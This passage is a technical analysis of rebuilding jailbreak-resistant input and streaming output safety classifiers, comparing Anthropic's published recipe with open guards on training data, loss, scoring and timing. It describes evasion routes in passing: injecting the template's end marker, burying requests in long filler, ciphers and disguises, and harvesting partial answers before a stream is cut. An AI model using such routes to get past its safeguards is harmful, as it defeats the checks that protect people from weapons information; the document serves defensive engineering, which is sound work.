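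In a note to the paper's first figure, Sharma and colleagues say they collected the pool from external contractors and did not use production data. Elsewhere they say the prototype's pool consisted of preference-modelling datasets. These record which of several answers to a prompt is better, and developers use them to train assistants. The two descriptions may refer to the same data, since contractors often make such comparisons, but the paper doesn't connect them. It also doesn't give the pool's size or its share of the training set.

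Contractors who know they are producing data probably write differently from people who want something done. Their inputs are probably shorter, for example, since those in Anthropic's sample of Claude.ai traffic were long. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data "more representative of production traffic" could improve the classifiers. Anthropic's pool was therefore a compromise, so outsiders are at less of a disadvantage with this data than with the helpful-only model.

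Open builders have several public collections to draw on. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists the ones it used:

| Collection | Records | Use in HaloGuard's data |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 49,550 | harmful and borderline prompts |
| Aegis 1.0 and 2.0 | 32,582 | harmful and borderline prompts |
| XSTest, safe part | 9,928 | harmless prompts that look dangerous |
| WildChat, violence-related part | 5,603 | borderline prompts from real users |
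| ToxicChat | 5,082 | unsafe and borderline conversation |

HaloGuard's pipeline uses these as examples of style and as difficult cases, and most of them mix harmful prompts with harmless ones, so none is a benign pool in Anthropic's sense. For everyday harmless text, the pipeline generates prompts in 17 categories, such as education, programming and daily life, which account for 216,137 records. Generating this text lets the builder target cases that classifiers are known to confuse, and HaloGuard's pipeline includes innocent role-play that resembles a jailbreak. However, the everyday examples then also come from a generator, and they keep any of its stylistic patterns that the pipeline fails to remove.

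A team that wants real conversations would probably start with WildChat, which has about a million logs of people using ChatGPT. Three precautions apply.

- Some of the conversations are harmful, so the team has to filter them before labelling the rest as harmless.
- Both Anthropic papers use WildChat to set thresholds. A team that follows them and also trains on WildChat needs to keep the two portions apart, or the false-positive rate will look better than it is.
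- The answers come from ChatGPT. For an output classifier, it would be better to run the prompts through the guarded model and use its answers, since those are what the classifier will read.

The amount of harmless data matters as well as its source. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), which covers Qwen3Guard-Stream and related guards, compares a balanced training set with one that has twice the proportion of safe examples. Training on the second set made the guard more permissive, and some borderline items changed from unsafe to safe.

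The extra harmless data may have produced that result by lowering scores overall, without making the guard worse. An operator can compensate by lowering the threshold. Anyone rebuilding the classifiers should therefore compare data mixtures at the same false-positive rate, so that they don't mistake a general shift in scores for a change in quality.

The Qwen team also used the effect to find ambiguous examples. It trained one guard with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones, had both label data they had not trained on, and marked the examples on which they disagreed as "controversial". (The report calls the model with extra safe examples the strict one, which contradicts its own finding and appears to be a mistake.) A rebuild could use the same method to choose examples for human review.

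### Scaling results without a scale

The largest gap in the published recipe is the amount of training data needed. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku classifiers on subsets of their training data and measured the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Larger subsets gave substantially better results, and more kinds of transformation and larger classifiers generally helped too. But the paper measures data relative to an undisclosed reference amount. The experiment on transformations, for example, used a quarter of that amount, measured in training tokens.

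The missing unit matters because the published curve would look the same whether Anthropic's full set had 10 million tokens or 10 billion. Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of the data raised the true-positive rate by five percentage points, and an outside team had 100 million tokens. If the full set had 10 million, the team would be more than three doublings above it and could stop generating data. If it had 10 billion, the team would be more than six doublings below, and its classifier might miss an additional third of the attacks.

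On Anthropic's curve, more data from this kind of pipeline kept improving performance over the range tested, so the generator was not simply repeating itself. A team that stops after a small first batch should expect to lose performance. But the curve does not give a target size for the training set, and its slope may not carry over to another constitution, a weaker generator or a different base model.

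The experiment on transformations seems to have kept the amount of training text fixed while increasing the number of transformations. If so, the improvement came from variety rather than volume, which would help a small team because writing another transformation takes less work than generating twice as much data. However, Anthropic ran the experiment at only one data size, and the benefit could be smaller with a larger set that already contains more varied examples.

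In the scaling results, the output classifiers did better on attacks with unfamiliar transformations than on attacks with familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The transformations changed the prompts, so the answers that the output classifiers checked were not necessarily unfamiliar. Some of the unfamiliar attacks also led the guarded model to give muddled answers, which probably looked more suspicious. The scores on held-out attacks are therefore weak evidence that more data helps output classifiers with new kinds of answer.

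Cunningham and colleagues trained their activation probe on about 25% of their dataset of exchanges and found that further examples did not improve it. They don't give the size of the full dataset, so the number of exchanges they used is unknown. It is not surprising that a linear probe needs less data than a language model, since it has far fewer adjustable weights.

Developers can get around the missing unit by training their rebuild on a quarter, half and all of its data, then plotting the true-positive rates at the same false-positive rate. If the last doubling still helps noticeably, more data is probably worth generating. These runs need not take long with a small classifier, since Astroware trained the smaller HaloGuard model on its whole dataset in eight hours on two H100 processors, and the larger one in 31 hours. Astroware publishes no such curve for its own data, which would have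 been the first public one with real units for a rebuild of this kind.

The extra data in such a test should be new material, because doubling a dataset by translating it could give a quite different slope from doubling it with new situations.

### How large the open training sets are

| Guard | Labelled examples | What they are | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | not published | prompts and answers, some very long | chemical weapons, or CBRN |
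| HaloGuard 1.0 | 1,259,451 | prompts of up to 1,200 tokens | 46 policies |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | over 1.19 million | 41.2% prompts, 58.8% responses | nine categories |
| DynaGuard, first training stage | 80,000 | conversations, each with a policy | rules set by the operator |

HaloGuard's figure is the only one here from a rebuild. It covers the whole dataset, of which 1,227,290 examples are for training. The dataset contains far fewer separate ideas than records. Only about 37% of the records are in English and the rest are translations, and many of the English records are altered copies of one another.

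The language shares in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* imply roughly 99,000 prompts and 162,000 responses in English, and more of both in Chinese. Some examples came from human annotators and some from language models. The Qwen team used base models, including one with 72 billion parameters, to generate unsafe answers. Base models are widely available, so they are another possible replacement for Anthropic's helpful-only model, although the report doesn't assess how accurate or detailed their dangerous answers are.

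These totals are a poor guide for a classifier with one narrow subject. HaloGuard's dataset has 440,545 harmful prompts for 29 harmful policies, or about 15,000 per policy if evenly divided, of which about 7,400 would be in English. Chemical weapons may have more than the average, because the pipeline generates more variations for its most dangerous categories, but Astroware doesn't give counts by policy. Qwen3Guard puts weapons in the same category as every other kind of violence, so its total is even less useful for estimating how much data covers any one of them.

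A broad dataset also has the wrong labels for a narrow classifier, since it marks requests for things like ransomware as harmful. To train a chemical-weapons classifier on a general moderation set, a team would have to relabel almost all of the harmful examples as harmless, leaving plenty of harmless data but very few harmful examples.

Counting examples is misleading when their lengths differ this much, because Anthropic might have used fewer examples than HaloGuard but much more text. Anthropic excluded examples of more than 100,000 tokens from its experiments on classifier size, so its data evidently included some that long. One of these has as many tokens as 83 HaloGuard prompts of the maximum length. Even if every prompt in HaloGuard's training set had reached that maximum, the set would total less than 1.5 billion tokens.

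A narrow classifier may need more or fewer than a million training examples. One subject involves fewer situations than 46 policies, which is a reason to use less data. But to resist a universal jailbreak, the classifier must recognise the same few dangerous requests in many disguises, and each disguise needs harmless examples too, or the classifier will treat the disguise itself as proof of harm. A general guard can do well on its benchmarks with only a few thousand English examples per policy, but no published result shows how well it would hold up against someone who spends thirty hours attacking a single policy.

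## The input classifier

Anthropic's input classifier produces a harm score using a language model's ability to predict the next token of a text. It reads the conversation inside a fixed template and predicts a single word.

### How a prediction becomes a score

Sharma and colleagues print the whole template in an appendix, which makes it the easiest part of the system to copy. It opens with the question of whether any turn in the conversation meets either of two criteria. The first is requesting or providing information that could help someone cause widespread harm with chemical weapons, and the second is trying to teach the model a code. Several paragraphs of guidance follow, with warnings that a harmful request may be buried in a long innocent text, presented as role-play or disguised with substitute words. The guidance also includes warnings against overreacting. A conversation about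 a cake recipe is fine unless something about it is obviously strange, and harm by non-chemical means doesn't count.

The conversation comes next, between two markers, together with the operator's system prompt if there is one. The template then repeats the question, gives two sentences as the permitted answers, and begins the reply with "The dialog was". Both answers start with those words and continue with either "harmful" or "not", so the classifier needs to predict only that next word.

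A natural score is the probability of "harmful" divided by the combined probability of "harmful" and "not". If the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.60 and "not" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. A system with a threshold of 0.7 would block the message. Training the model on many filled-in templates with the correct ending makes it assign that ending a higher probability.

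Google's ShieldGemma also compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", according to *DARWIN* (2026), which tests guard models against evolving jailbreaks. For Llama Guard 3 and the generative version of Qwen3Guard, *DARWIN* uses the label that the model writes. A written label is only a yes or no, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. With open weights, the operator can still look up the probabilities behind the label, and a rebuild needs them to set a threshold.

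The template leaves out the constitution and describes chemical-weapons harm only in a phrase, so an untrained model given the same template would apply a vaguer rule.

Most of the guidance comes before the conversation, so the system can process that part once and reuse the result, as Sharma and colleagues assume in their cost estimate. Users could type the marker that ends the conversation and then add their own instructions, so a rebuild should remove or alter that marker wherever it appears in a user's text.

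### The rule against codes

The template's second criterion covers ciphers, new languages and any other form of encryption, which makes up for the output classifier's lack of access to the prompt. The template also requires the input classifier to flag completely unintelligible conversations.

In their method section, Sharma and colleagues describe the training target more broadly, including any attempt to obscure the answer so that nobody could understand it without the input. Taken literally, that would cover a request to answer a multiple-choice question with only a letter. Anthropic surely didn't intend this, but the published wording doesn't show where a rebuild should draw the line.

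The rule itself causes some false positives. A teacher demonstrating the Caesar cipher, a novelist inventing a language and a child teaching the chatbot pig Latin would all break it. The instruction about unintelligible text could also catch a garbled document or a language the classifier reads poorly. The language problem would probably be worse in a rebuild, since a small open model is likely to understand fewer languages than Claude. The paper's headline refusal figures combine both criteria, so they don't show how many refusals the rule against codes causes.

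The published constitution has no category for codes or ciphers. A team that generates its training data only from the constitution will therefore have no examples labelled harmful under this rule, even if it copies the template word for word. The team has to write this category itself, and should probably also cover related harmless topics, such as the history of cryptography, so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag the whole subject.

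An operator whose output classifier also reads the prompt has less need for such a strict rule.

### Long conversations

Anthropic wraps the entire input in the template, even when the input is many thousands of tokens long. *HaloGuard 1.0*, whose training prompts are much shorter, recommends splitting long text into overlapping pieces, classifying each one, and flagging the whole input if any piece is unsafe. With pieces of 4,096 tokens that start 2,048 tokens apart, a 10,000-token input takes about four passes.

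Classifying each window separately works against an attacker who hides a complete harmful request behind pages of filler, because some window will probably contain the request. Astroware also claims that it catches requests spread over a long text, but this is less convincing, because every window may look harmless if the parts are further apart than one window. Classifying the whole input at once avoids this problem, but it requires a model that can handle long texts and has been trained on examples of similar length.

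### Next-token prediction and the value head

The main alternative to next-token prediction is a value head, a small new layer that turns the model's internal state into a score. Sharma and colleagues trained input and output classifiers both ways. Next-token prediction did better for both, by a larger margin for the input classifier. They still used a value head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler.

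They suggest several hypotheses for the result. Next-token prediction resembles pretraining, so the model may be able to use more of what it learned about language in pretraining. A value head adds new parameters, which may overfit, meaning that they fit peculiarities of the training examples that don't hold elsewhere. The template also explains the task and names the possible answers, which may help.

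The last explanation implies that the value-head classifiers did not receive the same context. If so, the experiment changed both the output layer and the prompt, and some of the gain may have come from the prompt. A rebuild could check this by using the template with a value-head classifier too.

An open experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained models with 400 million parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using about 29,000 examples from the Aegis 2.0 collection. It made little difference whether the label came from a classification head or a generated word, both when they trained all the weights and when they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them.

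The team works at a company, Fiddler AI, but the experiment is careful, with up to 15 repeated runs for each setting and an analysis plan fixed in advance. It doesn't refute Anthropic's result, because a 400-million-parameter model has less knowledge to draw on than Claude, and Alderete and colleagues measured accuracy on a general safety dataset, not the detection of jailbreaks at a fixed false-positive rate. They also point out that generating a verdict demands more of the model, which must shift probability towards the right word in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, whereas a head only requires it to make the two classes separable. The advantage of next-token prediction might therefore grow with model size, though neither paper tests this.

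A classifier that generates its answer as text can also be trained to explain it. When Alderete and colleagues trained their LoRA models to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict, accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points. Training with a sentence of the same length but no relevant content did not help. Because the verdict comes first, an operator can stop the model before it generates the explanation.

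The verdict word may not provide the best score, even for a model that can generate verdicts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which is built on a model that learns by filling in masked text. LLaDA-Guard compares how well a message fits two assumptions, that it is safe and that it is unsafe. With the same weights, this method beat verdict-word scoring on every held-out dataset. The F1 gains were largest on model responses, where they averaged about four points. (F1 is a score that falls when a classifier misses harmful items or flags harmless ones.) The result may not hold for ordinary language models, or for a model trained specifically for verdict-word scoring.

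### Starting from a base model

Sharma and colleagues also tested which version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was the best starting point. They fine-tuned three versions with the same data and training settings: a base model, a version with additional helpful-only training, and an assistant trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. The base model produced the best input and output classifiers.

They suggest that assistant training already teaches the model a boundary between harmful and harmless content, which may conflict with the constitution. For instance, an assistant may have learned to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while the chemical-weapons constitution covers only a narrow part of that subject. Fine-tuning then has to undo the old boundary as well as teach the new one. They think the helpful-only version did worse for similar reasons.

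That explanation is plausible for the assistant but weaker for the helpful-only model, whose extra training should have reduced its tendency to classify too much as harmful. Perhaps any heavy training after pretraining makes a model harder to retrain. The fixed training settings may also have happened to suit the base model. Trying several learning rates for each starting point would help rule this out.

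If base models do better because an assistant model's definition of harm conflicts with the constitution's, their advantage should depend on the policy. The definitions would conflict under a constitution that classes ransomware as harmless, but the assistant model's definition might be a useful starting point for a general guard that blocks weapons, fraud and self-harm.

Open guards don't follow one practice:

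| Guard | Starting model | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers | Claude 3.5 Haiku | base |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Qwen3 | assistant |
| Guards in *Safety Through Reasoning* | Llama 3.1 8B | assistant |
| Alderete and colleagues' classifiers | Ettin 400M | base |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | Qwen3.5 | unclear |
| WildGuard | Mistral 7B | unclear |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | unclear |

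*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* states that the generative guard starts from instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. This suits the guard's design because its prompt lists the safety categories and specifies a format for the reply. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) also starts from an instruction-tuned model in its experiments comparing guards that reason before their verdict with guards that don't.

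Some descriptions are too loose to show whether the starting model was instruction-tuned. Astroware writes that it used "Qwen3.5 base models", which could mean models without assistant training or simply the models it built on. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning damages guards, names the model families behind WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 but not the versions. *HaloGuard 1.0* credits the original Llama Guard with establishing the use of instruction-tuned models, but this description is second-hand and may not apply to Llama Guard 3.

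One search of arXiv found no test of Anthropic's finding on open weights. Comparing existing guards can't settle the question, because they also differ in data, size and policy. A direct test would take fairly few resources. Several open model families come in both base and assistant versions, so a team could train one classifier from each on the same data, tune each one's learning rate separately, and compare their true-positive rates at the same false-positive rate. The test would be worth running with both a narrow constitution and a broad one.

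### Larger classifiers

To test the effect of size, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same data and training settings. At a fixed false-positive rate, larger classifiers caught more attacks. Larger input classifiers also lost less performance when the attacks used unfamiliar techniques. The second result matters more for security because attackers can choose techniques missing from the training data.

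The Haiku classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which contains much harder science questions. At a fixed robustness of 20%, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless questions from both sets. Sharma and colleagues attribute the high GPQA figure mainly to the classifier's limited ability, because separating advanced chemistry from weapons chemistry requires understanding the chemistry. A rebuild with a very small model may therefore flag too many harmless questions from chemists.

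Larger open classifiers also perform better, though the gains are modest. The generative Qwen3Guard models average 88.1 F1 on English prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 89.3 at 4 billion and 90.0 at 8 billion. These averages use whichever of two strictness settings works better on each benchmark. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, also finds that larger Qwen3Guard models detect unsafe content better.

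HaloGuard's evidence is harder to interpret. Increasing the model from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters reduced the share of harmful prompts it missed from 9.5% to 7.7%. But the larger model's false-positive rate is 3.5% in Astroware's abstract and 4.7% in its results table, which lists 4.3% for the smaller model. If the table is right, the larger model may have caught more harmful prompts partly by flagging more prompts overall, including harmless ones.

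These small gains may understate the value of size, since benchmark scores are poor evidence of resistance to a patient attacker.

### Prompting an existing model

A team could also skip training and prompt a capable general model with the template. Anthropic began this way and had outsiders attack its early prompted classifiers. For the comparison in the paper, it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the template alone, with instructions to reason before answering, and with 32 examples in the prompt. Although Haiku is the smaller model, the fine-tuned Haiku classifiers resisted more attacks than any of these and refused less ordinary traffic. They also cost less.

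Sharma and colleagues then added more examples to the prompt. They chose training items that the prompted classifier had misclassified, kept those under 1,000 tokens, and used equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. More examples generally helped, but the prompted model still did not match the smaller fine-tuned classifier. Each example also lengthens the prompt, so this approach eventually becomes impractical.

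Cost is another disadvantage when the prompted model is as expensive as the guarded one. Both models process the same long conversation, which accounts for most of the cost when answers are short, so adding the classifiers nearly doubles the total. Reasoning adds to the cost, using about 230 tokens per input in Anthropic's sample.

Alderete and colleagues found that fine-tuning a small model does not always work better than prompting a larger one. Their fine-tuned 400-million-parameter models beat a prompted 8-billion-parameter model on prompts like those in the training data, but trailed it by 8 to 23 percentage points on adversarial jailbreaks. The fine-tuned models also flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, while the prompted model flagged 2% to 3%.

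The two results are compatible because Anthropic fine-tuned a much stronger model on data full of disguised attacks and carefully chosen harmless examples, whereas Alderete and colleagues used a small model and one general dataset. A low-budget rebuild could easily resemble the latter more than Anthropic's. Its developers should therefore compare it with a prompted open model on the same unfamiliar attacks and borderline harmless questions before concluding that training has helped. Prompting, which FAR.AI's pipeline uses, is also a reasonable way to start for a team without training data.

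### The missing training settings

Sharma and colleagues don't give the classifiers' parameter counts, learning rate, batch size or number of epochs (passes through the training data). Without parameter counts, a builder can't tell which open model is comparable to Haiku. The other settings probably mattered too, because Anthropic lists "choosing better hyperparameters" among the improvements between its prototype and the later system.

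Alderete and colleagues found that training all the weights beat LoRA by two to three percentage points at conventional learning rates. For one of their two model types, the gap disappeared when they chose both learning rates with the same search. A rebuild with a poorly chosen learning rate could lose a similar amount, and its builders could wrongly blame the data.

*HaloGuard 1.0* fills some of the gaps for an open model. Astroware trained all the weights for three epochs, with settings that imply 128 packed sequences per update. Packing joins short examples into one sequence to save computation. The report omits the learning rate, so a team starting from this recipe would still need to search for one. It also gives the number of packed sequences as 703,815 in one place and 452,180 in another, so training took about 16,500 or 10,600 updates, depending on which number is right.

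## The output classifier that scores text as it is generated

An output classifier has to score an answer at every token, before the rest of it exists, whereas an input classifier can score the complete message. Each answer in the output classifier's training data also usually has only one label for the whole text. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins by saying what you would first need to synthesise a compound. It could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Stopping the answer at that point will interrupt some harmless answers, but letting it continue may allow the user to read the procedure.

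Anthropic's solution was to give every prefix (the text from the start of the answer up to some token) the label of the complete answer. A harmful answer of 600 tokens therefore yields 600 prefixes labelled "harmful", even if the first is only the word "To". Harmless answers also start with "To", and their prefixes are labelled "harmless". If 30 of every 100 answers with the same opening turn out to be harmful, the score that minimises the training loss for that opening is 0.3. The classifier learns to forecast whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the forecast should become more accurate as more text arrives.

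### The published loss

The output classifier's value head, which Anthropic kept for ease of streaming despite its lower accuracy, gives each token a score between 0 and 1. For an answer of T tokens, Sharma and colleagues minimise this loss:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + BCE(y, p(1)) + BCE(y, p(2)) + … + BCE(y, p(T))

Here y is the label of the whole answer (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and p(t) is the predicted probability of harm after token t. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln(p) for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. It is near zero when p is close to y and becomes very large as p approaches the opposite label.

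The next-token loss is the ordinary pretraining loss on the text of the answer, weighted by λ. Sharma and colleagues include it as regularisation, following the 2018 paper that introduced OpenAI's first GPT model. It presumably keeps the classifier from losing its general knowledge of language while it learns the narrow task.

There are two natural ways to obtain p(t). The direct reading uses the value head's score at token t, written s(t) below. The other uses the highest score so far. Anthropic starts with the direct reading and gradually changes to the maximum:

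p(t) = (1 − ω) × s(t) + ω × max(s(1), …, s(t))

The weight ω rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, then stays at 1. In a run of 10,000 steps, it would be 0.5 at step 3,750 and 1 from step 7,500 onwards.

The maximum matches deployment because the system cannot resume an answer after stopping it. Suppose the threshold is 0.65 and the third token of a harmless answer scores 0.7. The system stops the answer there, so later scores of 0.3 and 0.4 would not change what the user sees. Under the direct reading, the classifier is still rewarded for those low scores.

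The two readings give the same result at deployment, because the maximum first exceeds the threshold at the first token that does. The choice between them affects only what the classifier learns.

### A five-token example

Suppose the value head scores the five tokens of an answer at 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4. The table gives the summed cross-entropy under each reading, without the next-token term.

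| Reading | p(1) to p(5) | Loss if harmful | Loss if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, ω = 0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.4 | 6.39 | 2.40 |
| Halfway, ω = 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.55 | 5.56 | 3.02 |
| Maximum, ω = 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 4.98 | 3.94 |

If the answer is harmful, the maximum gives the lower loss, because the classifier detected the harm at the third token and the maximum does not penalise lower scores afterwards. If the answer is harmless, the 0.7 is a false alarm, and the maximum counts it at the third, fourth and fifth tokens, adding 1.20 to the loss each time. This one spike accounts for 3.61 of the 3.94. In an answer of 600 tokens, a spike at token 100 would count 501 times if no later token scored higher.

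The same example shows why the maximum is unstable early in training. Training adjusts each token's score in proportion to a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that score would change the loss. For the harmless answer, the direct reading pushes all five scores down, with gradients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4. (These are gradients with respect to the value head's output before its conversion to a probability.) With the maximum, the first two gradients stay the same, the third triples to 2.1, and the last two drop to 0.

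Learning mostly from the highest-scoring token is useful once that token marks something suspicious. At the start of training the scores mean little, so the highest one may fall on a comma, and the classifier then learns mostly about that comma. Anthropic begins with the direct reading because it gives every token its own training signal.

The maximum also discourages high scores early in an answer. Suppose the opening that leads to harm in 30 of 100 answers is one token long, the second token shows whether the answer will be harmful, and every answer has 100 tokens. With the direct reading, the best score for the opening is 0.3. With the maximum, it falls to about 0.004, because the opening's score carries through to the end of each harmless answer. A real classifier won't reach these ideal values, but the maximum should still lead to fewer false alarms and give less warning before harm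 appears.

Sharma and colleagues say that the maximum improved performance in practice and that the gradual change kept training stable. They give no figures for either claim, so anyone rebuilding the classifier would have to test whether the blend is worth the extra work.

### Stopping in time

Most of Anthropic's automated tests used complete answers. A classifier could do well on them even if it flagged each harmful answer only at the last sentence, after the user had read the rest. Sharma and colleagues therefore checked separately how early the classifier flagged harmful text, using 10,000 outputs from attacks on the chemical-weapons version.

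The system blocked 96.70% of these attacks. When only the output classifier blocked an attack, the researchers cut the answer at the first token that scored above the threshold. A language model then compared the text before the cut with a helpful-only model's answer and judged whether that text was still harmful. It judged the text harmful in 117 cases, so the classifier stopped the answer too late in 1.17% of the attacks.

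That percentage may make the output classifier's timing look better than it is, because the 10,000 includes every attack that the input classifier blocked. The late stops should be compared with the number of attacks that the output classifier stopped by itself, which the paper doesn't give. If it stopped 5,000, it was late in about 2% of cases, but if it stopped 500, it was late in about 23%. The smaller number is plausible, since the input classifier did most of the blocking when Anthropic replayed the human attacks.

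The system did not block 330 other outputs at all. Including the 117 it blocked late, up to 447 attacks, or about 4.5%, could have given the user something harmful.

The timing check evaluates each truncated answer separately, so it does not cover an attacker who asks about a different step each time and keeps whatever appears before the stream stops. The input classifier might catch the repeated requests, but the timing check doesn't test this.

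A coding error in Anthropic's bug bounty also caused late blocking. It let through up to 128 tokens, about a fifth of a typical answer in Anthropic's traffic sample, after the classifier had correctly flagged the output, so a better classifier would not have prevented the leak.

In a rebuild, the code that releases text needs its own test, separate from any test of the classifier. A simple test replaces the classifier with a dummy that always flags the fiftieth token, then checks exactly what reaches the user. The test should cover several simultaneous users and a slow classifier, because delays are most likely under load.

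A short buffer would reduce the harm from late detection. The system holds back the latest tokens, say the last fifty, and deletes them if the classifier flags the text. Lenin and colleagues' guard also lets through harmful text generated before the flag, so they recommend a buffer to operators who cannot accept any leakage on the most severe subjects. The buffer delays the answer slightly.

*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee for a much simpler kind of filter. It describes a mechanism that enforces a narrow text policy on a stream exactly as if the system had checked the whole answer before releasing any of it. The mechanism can't handle paraphrase or context, so it can't replace a trained classifier, but it shows that a team can specify the release step precisely and check that it meets the specification.

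### What the description leaves out

The biggest gap is the value of λ, the weight on the next-token loss, which Sharma and colleagues do not give. A value from another project may not carry over, because the effect of λ depends on whether the code sums or averages that loss over the answer. A rebuild could start with λ at zero and add the next-token loss only if it helps.

The published formula also sums the cross-entropy without dividing by the number of tokens. If the formula is used as written, a 6,000-token answer counts about ten times as much as a 600-token one, so a few very long answers could dominate training. Anthropic's code may correct for this, but the paper doesn't mention a correction. Qwen3Guard-Stream averages the loss over the answer's tokens, which is probably safer when lengths vary a lot.

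The optimiser settings and the number of parameters are missing too, as they are for the input classifier. Lenin and colleagues give usable starting values for an open model with 0.8 billion parameters, although they used a different loss:

- a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the language model and ten times that for the value head
- 32 answers per update, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per example
- two passes through 478,532 answers, which took 4.6 hours on two H100 processors

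They also found that the value head's starting weights matter. Small random weights, the usual choice, produced large scores before any training because the model's internal states were large. The first update was then so big that the classifier gave every token the same prediction. Setting the weights to zero solved the problem, since every token then starts with a prediction of 0.5. Sharma and colleagues don't say how they initialised theirs, and a team that ran into this failure could easily mistake it for a problem with the loss function.

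### Labelling the point where harm begins

Several open guards use labels that mark where an answer becomes harmful. Text before that point counts as safe, so the classifier learns to recognise harm that has already appeared. Anthropic's loss instead trains the classifier to forecast harm, which can stop an answer before the harm appears but also risks stopping answers that would have been harmless. The drawback of marking where harm begins is that someone has to find that point in every harmful answer.

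Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers automated this search. For each token of an unsafe answer, they had several language models continue the answer from that point, then classified the continuations with their full-answer guard, Qwen3Guard-Gen. The token became a candidate if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. They chose 85% because that threshold agreed well with human annotators in a pilot.

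This method is flawed because a model may continue even a harmless opening harmfully. A second model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, therefore judged only the text up to the candidate token. The first token to pass both tests marks the boundary. Every earlier token counts as safe, and every later one takes the label of the whole answer. The procedure takes a lot of compute, because an answer of 300 tokens with four continuations per token would need 1,200 continuations. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* credits earlier work by Zhang and colleagues for the labelling idea.

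Qwen3Guard-Stream is a Qwen3 model with two small classification heads on its final layer, one for the user's prompt and one for the answer. The answer head gives each token a severity level and a harm category. Averaged over seven English collections of labelled answers, the model's three sizes score between 79.2 and 81.8 F1. The versions that classify the full answer score two to three points higher, between 82.0 and 83.9.

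To measure delay, the Qwen team had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of cases. On 569 samples that also included a reasoning model's thinking, the guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in only 66.8% of cases. A delay of that length was enough to produce the apparent universal jailbreak in Anthropic's bug bounty. The figures may be somewhat favourable, because the team removed samples on which the annotators disagreed, and these were probably the harder ones.

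Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe. In the five-token example, Anthropic's rule with a threshold of 0.65 would stop the answer at the third token, while a two-token rule with the same threshold would let it continue. HaloGuard 2.0 compromises by flagging an answer when two consecutive tokens reach 0.70 or a single token reaches 0.975, so it can still catch a harmful one-word answer.

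A team that combines a two-token rule with Anthropic's loss should replace the maximum in the loss with the highest score that two neighbouring tokens have both reached, which is 0.3 in the example. Otherwise, training would penalise isolated spikes that the deployed system ignores.

### When the guard judges the question

In the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, a streaming guard, 97.8% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token. The guard also receives the prompt, so it could score well in training by judging whether the prompt looked dangerous, without using the answer.

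Lenin and colleagues tested whether the guard was reacting to the prompt rather than the answer, using 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. After the first phase of training, the guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm started, because it was mostly reacting to the prompt.

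The developers corrected this with 106,043 new answers, in which every safe answer had a harmful counterpart of similar length and wording. About half of the harmful counterparts began with safe text. The generator wrote the safe and harmful parts separately, so the developers knew exactly where the harm began. For the first training set, they had relied on a judge model to quote the first harmful passage. The loss weighted tokens within 16 places of a change from safe to harmful five times as heavily as other tokens in the first phase and three times as heavily in the second.

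When the developers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful counterparts, the false-positive rate halved, but the share of harmful answers the classifier caught fell by 17 percentage points. It had apparently learned to classify whole topics as safe.

The corrected model located harm better but scored worse on benchmarks, so Astroware averaged its weights with the original model's and released the result. The released model scores 83.6 F1 on six English benchmarks, compared with 81.0 for the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model, though its score is somewhat inflated, as noted earlier. Across the six benchmarks, it flags 14.3% of safe answers and misses 19.5% of harmful ones.

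The averaging also lost much of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round of the same process, the averaged model had an "onset recall" of 47.6%, presumably the share of mid-answer harm it caught. The corrected model alone reached 72.6%, though its F1 was about five points lower. An operator worried about weapons instructions might reasonably prefer the corrected model, because F1 does not measure how early an answer is stopped.

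Anthropic's 2025 output classifier doesn't receive the prompt, so it can't use it as a shortcut. It could still learn a similar shortcut from the answers if harmful training answers tend to start with the same eager phrase. The matched-pair test would also detect this and needs only a few hundred answers, so any rebuild of the output classifier should include it.

### Deciding at the end of each sentence

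In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a guard that checks an answer one sentence at a time. They argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions. This is only partly right, because a token-level guard's score also depends on all the text before the token. But unfinished sentences are often ambiguous, and waiting for the end makes some of them clearer.

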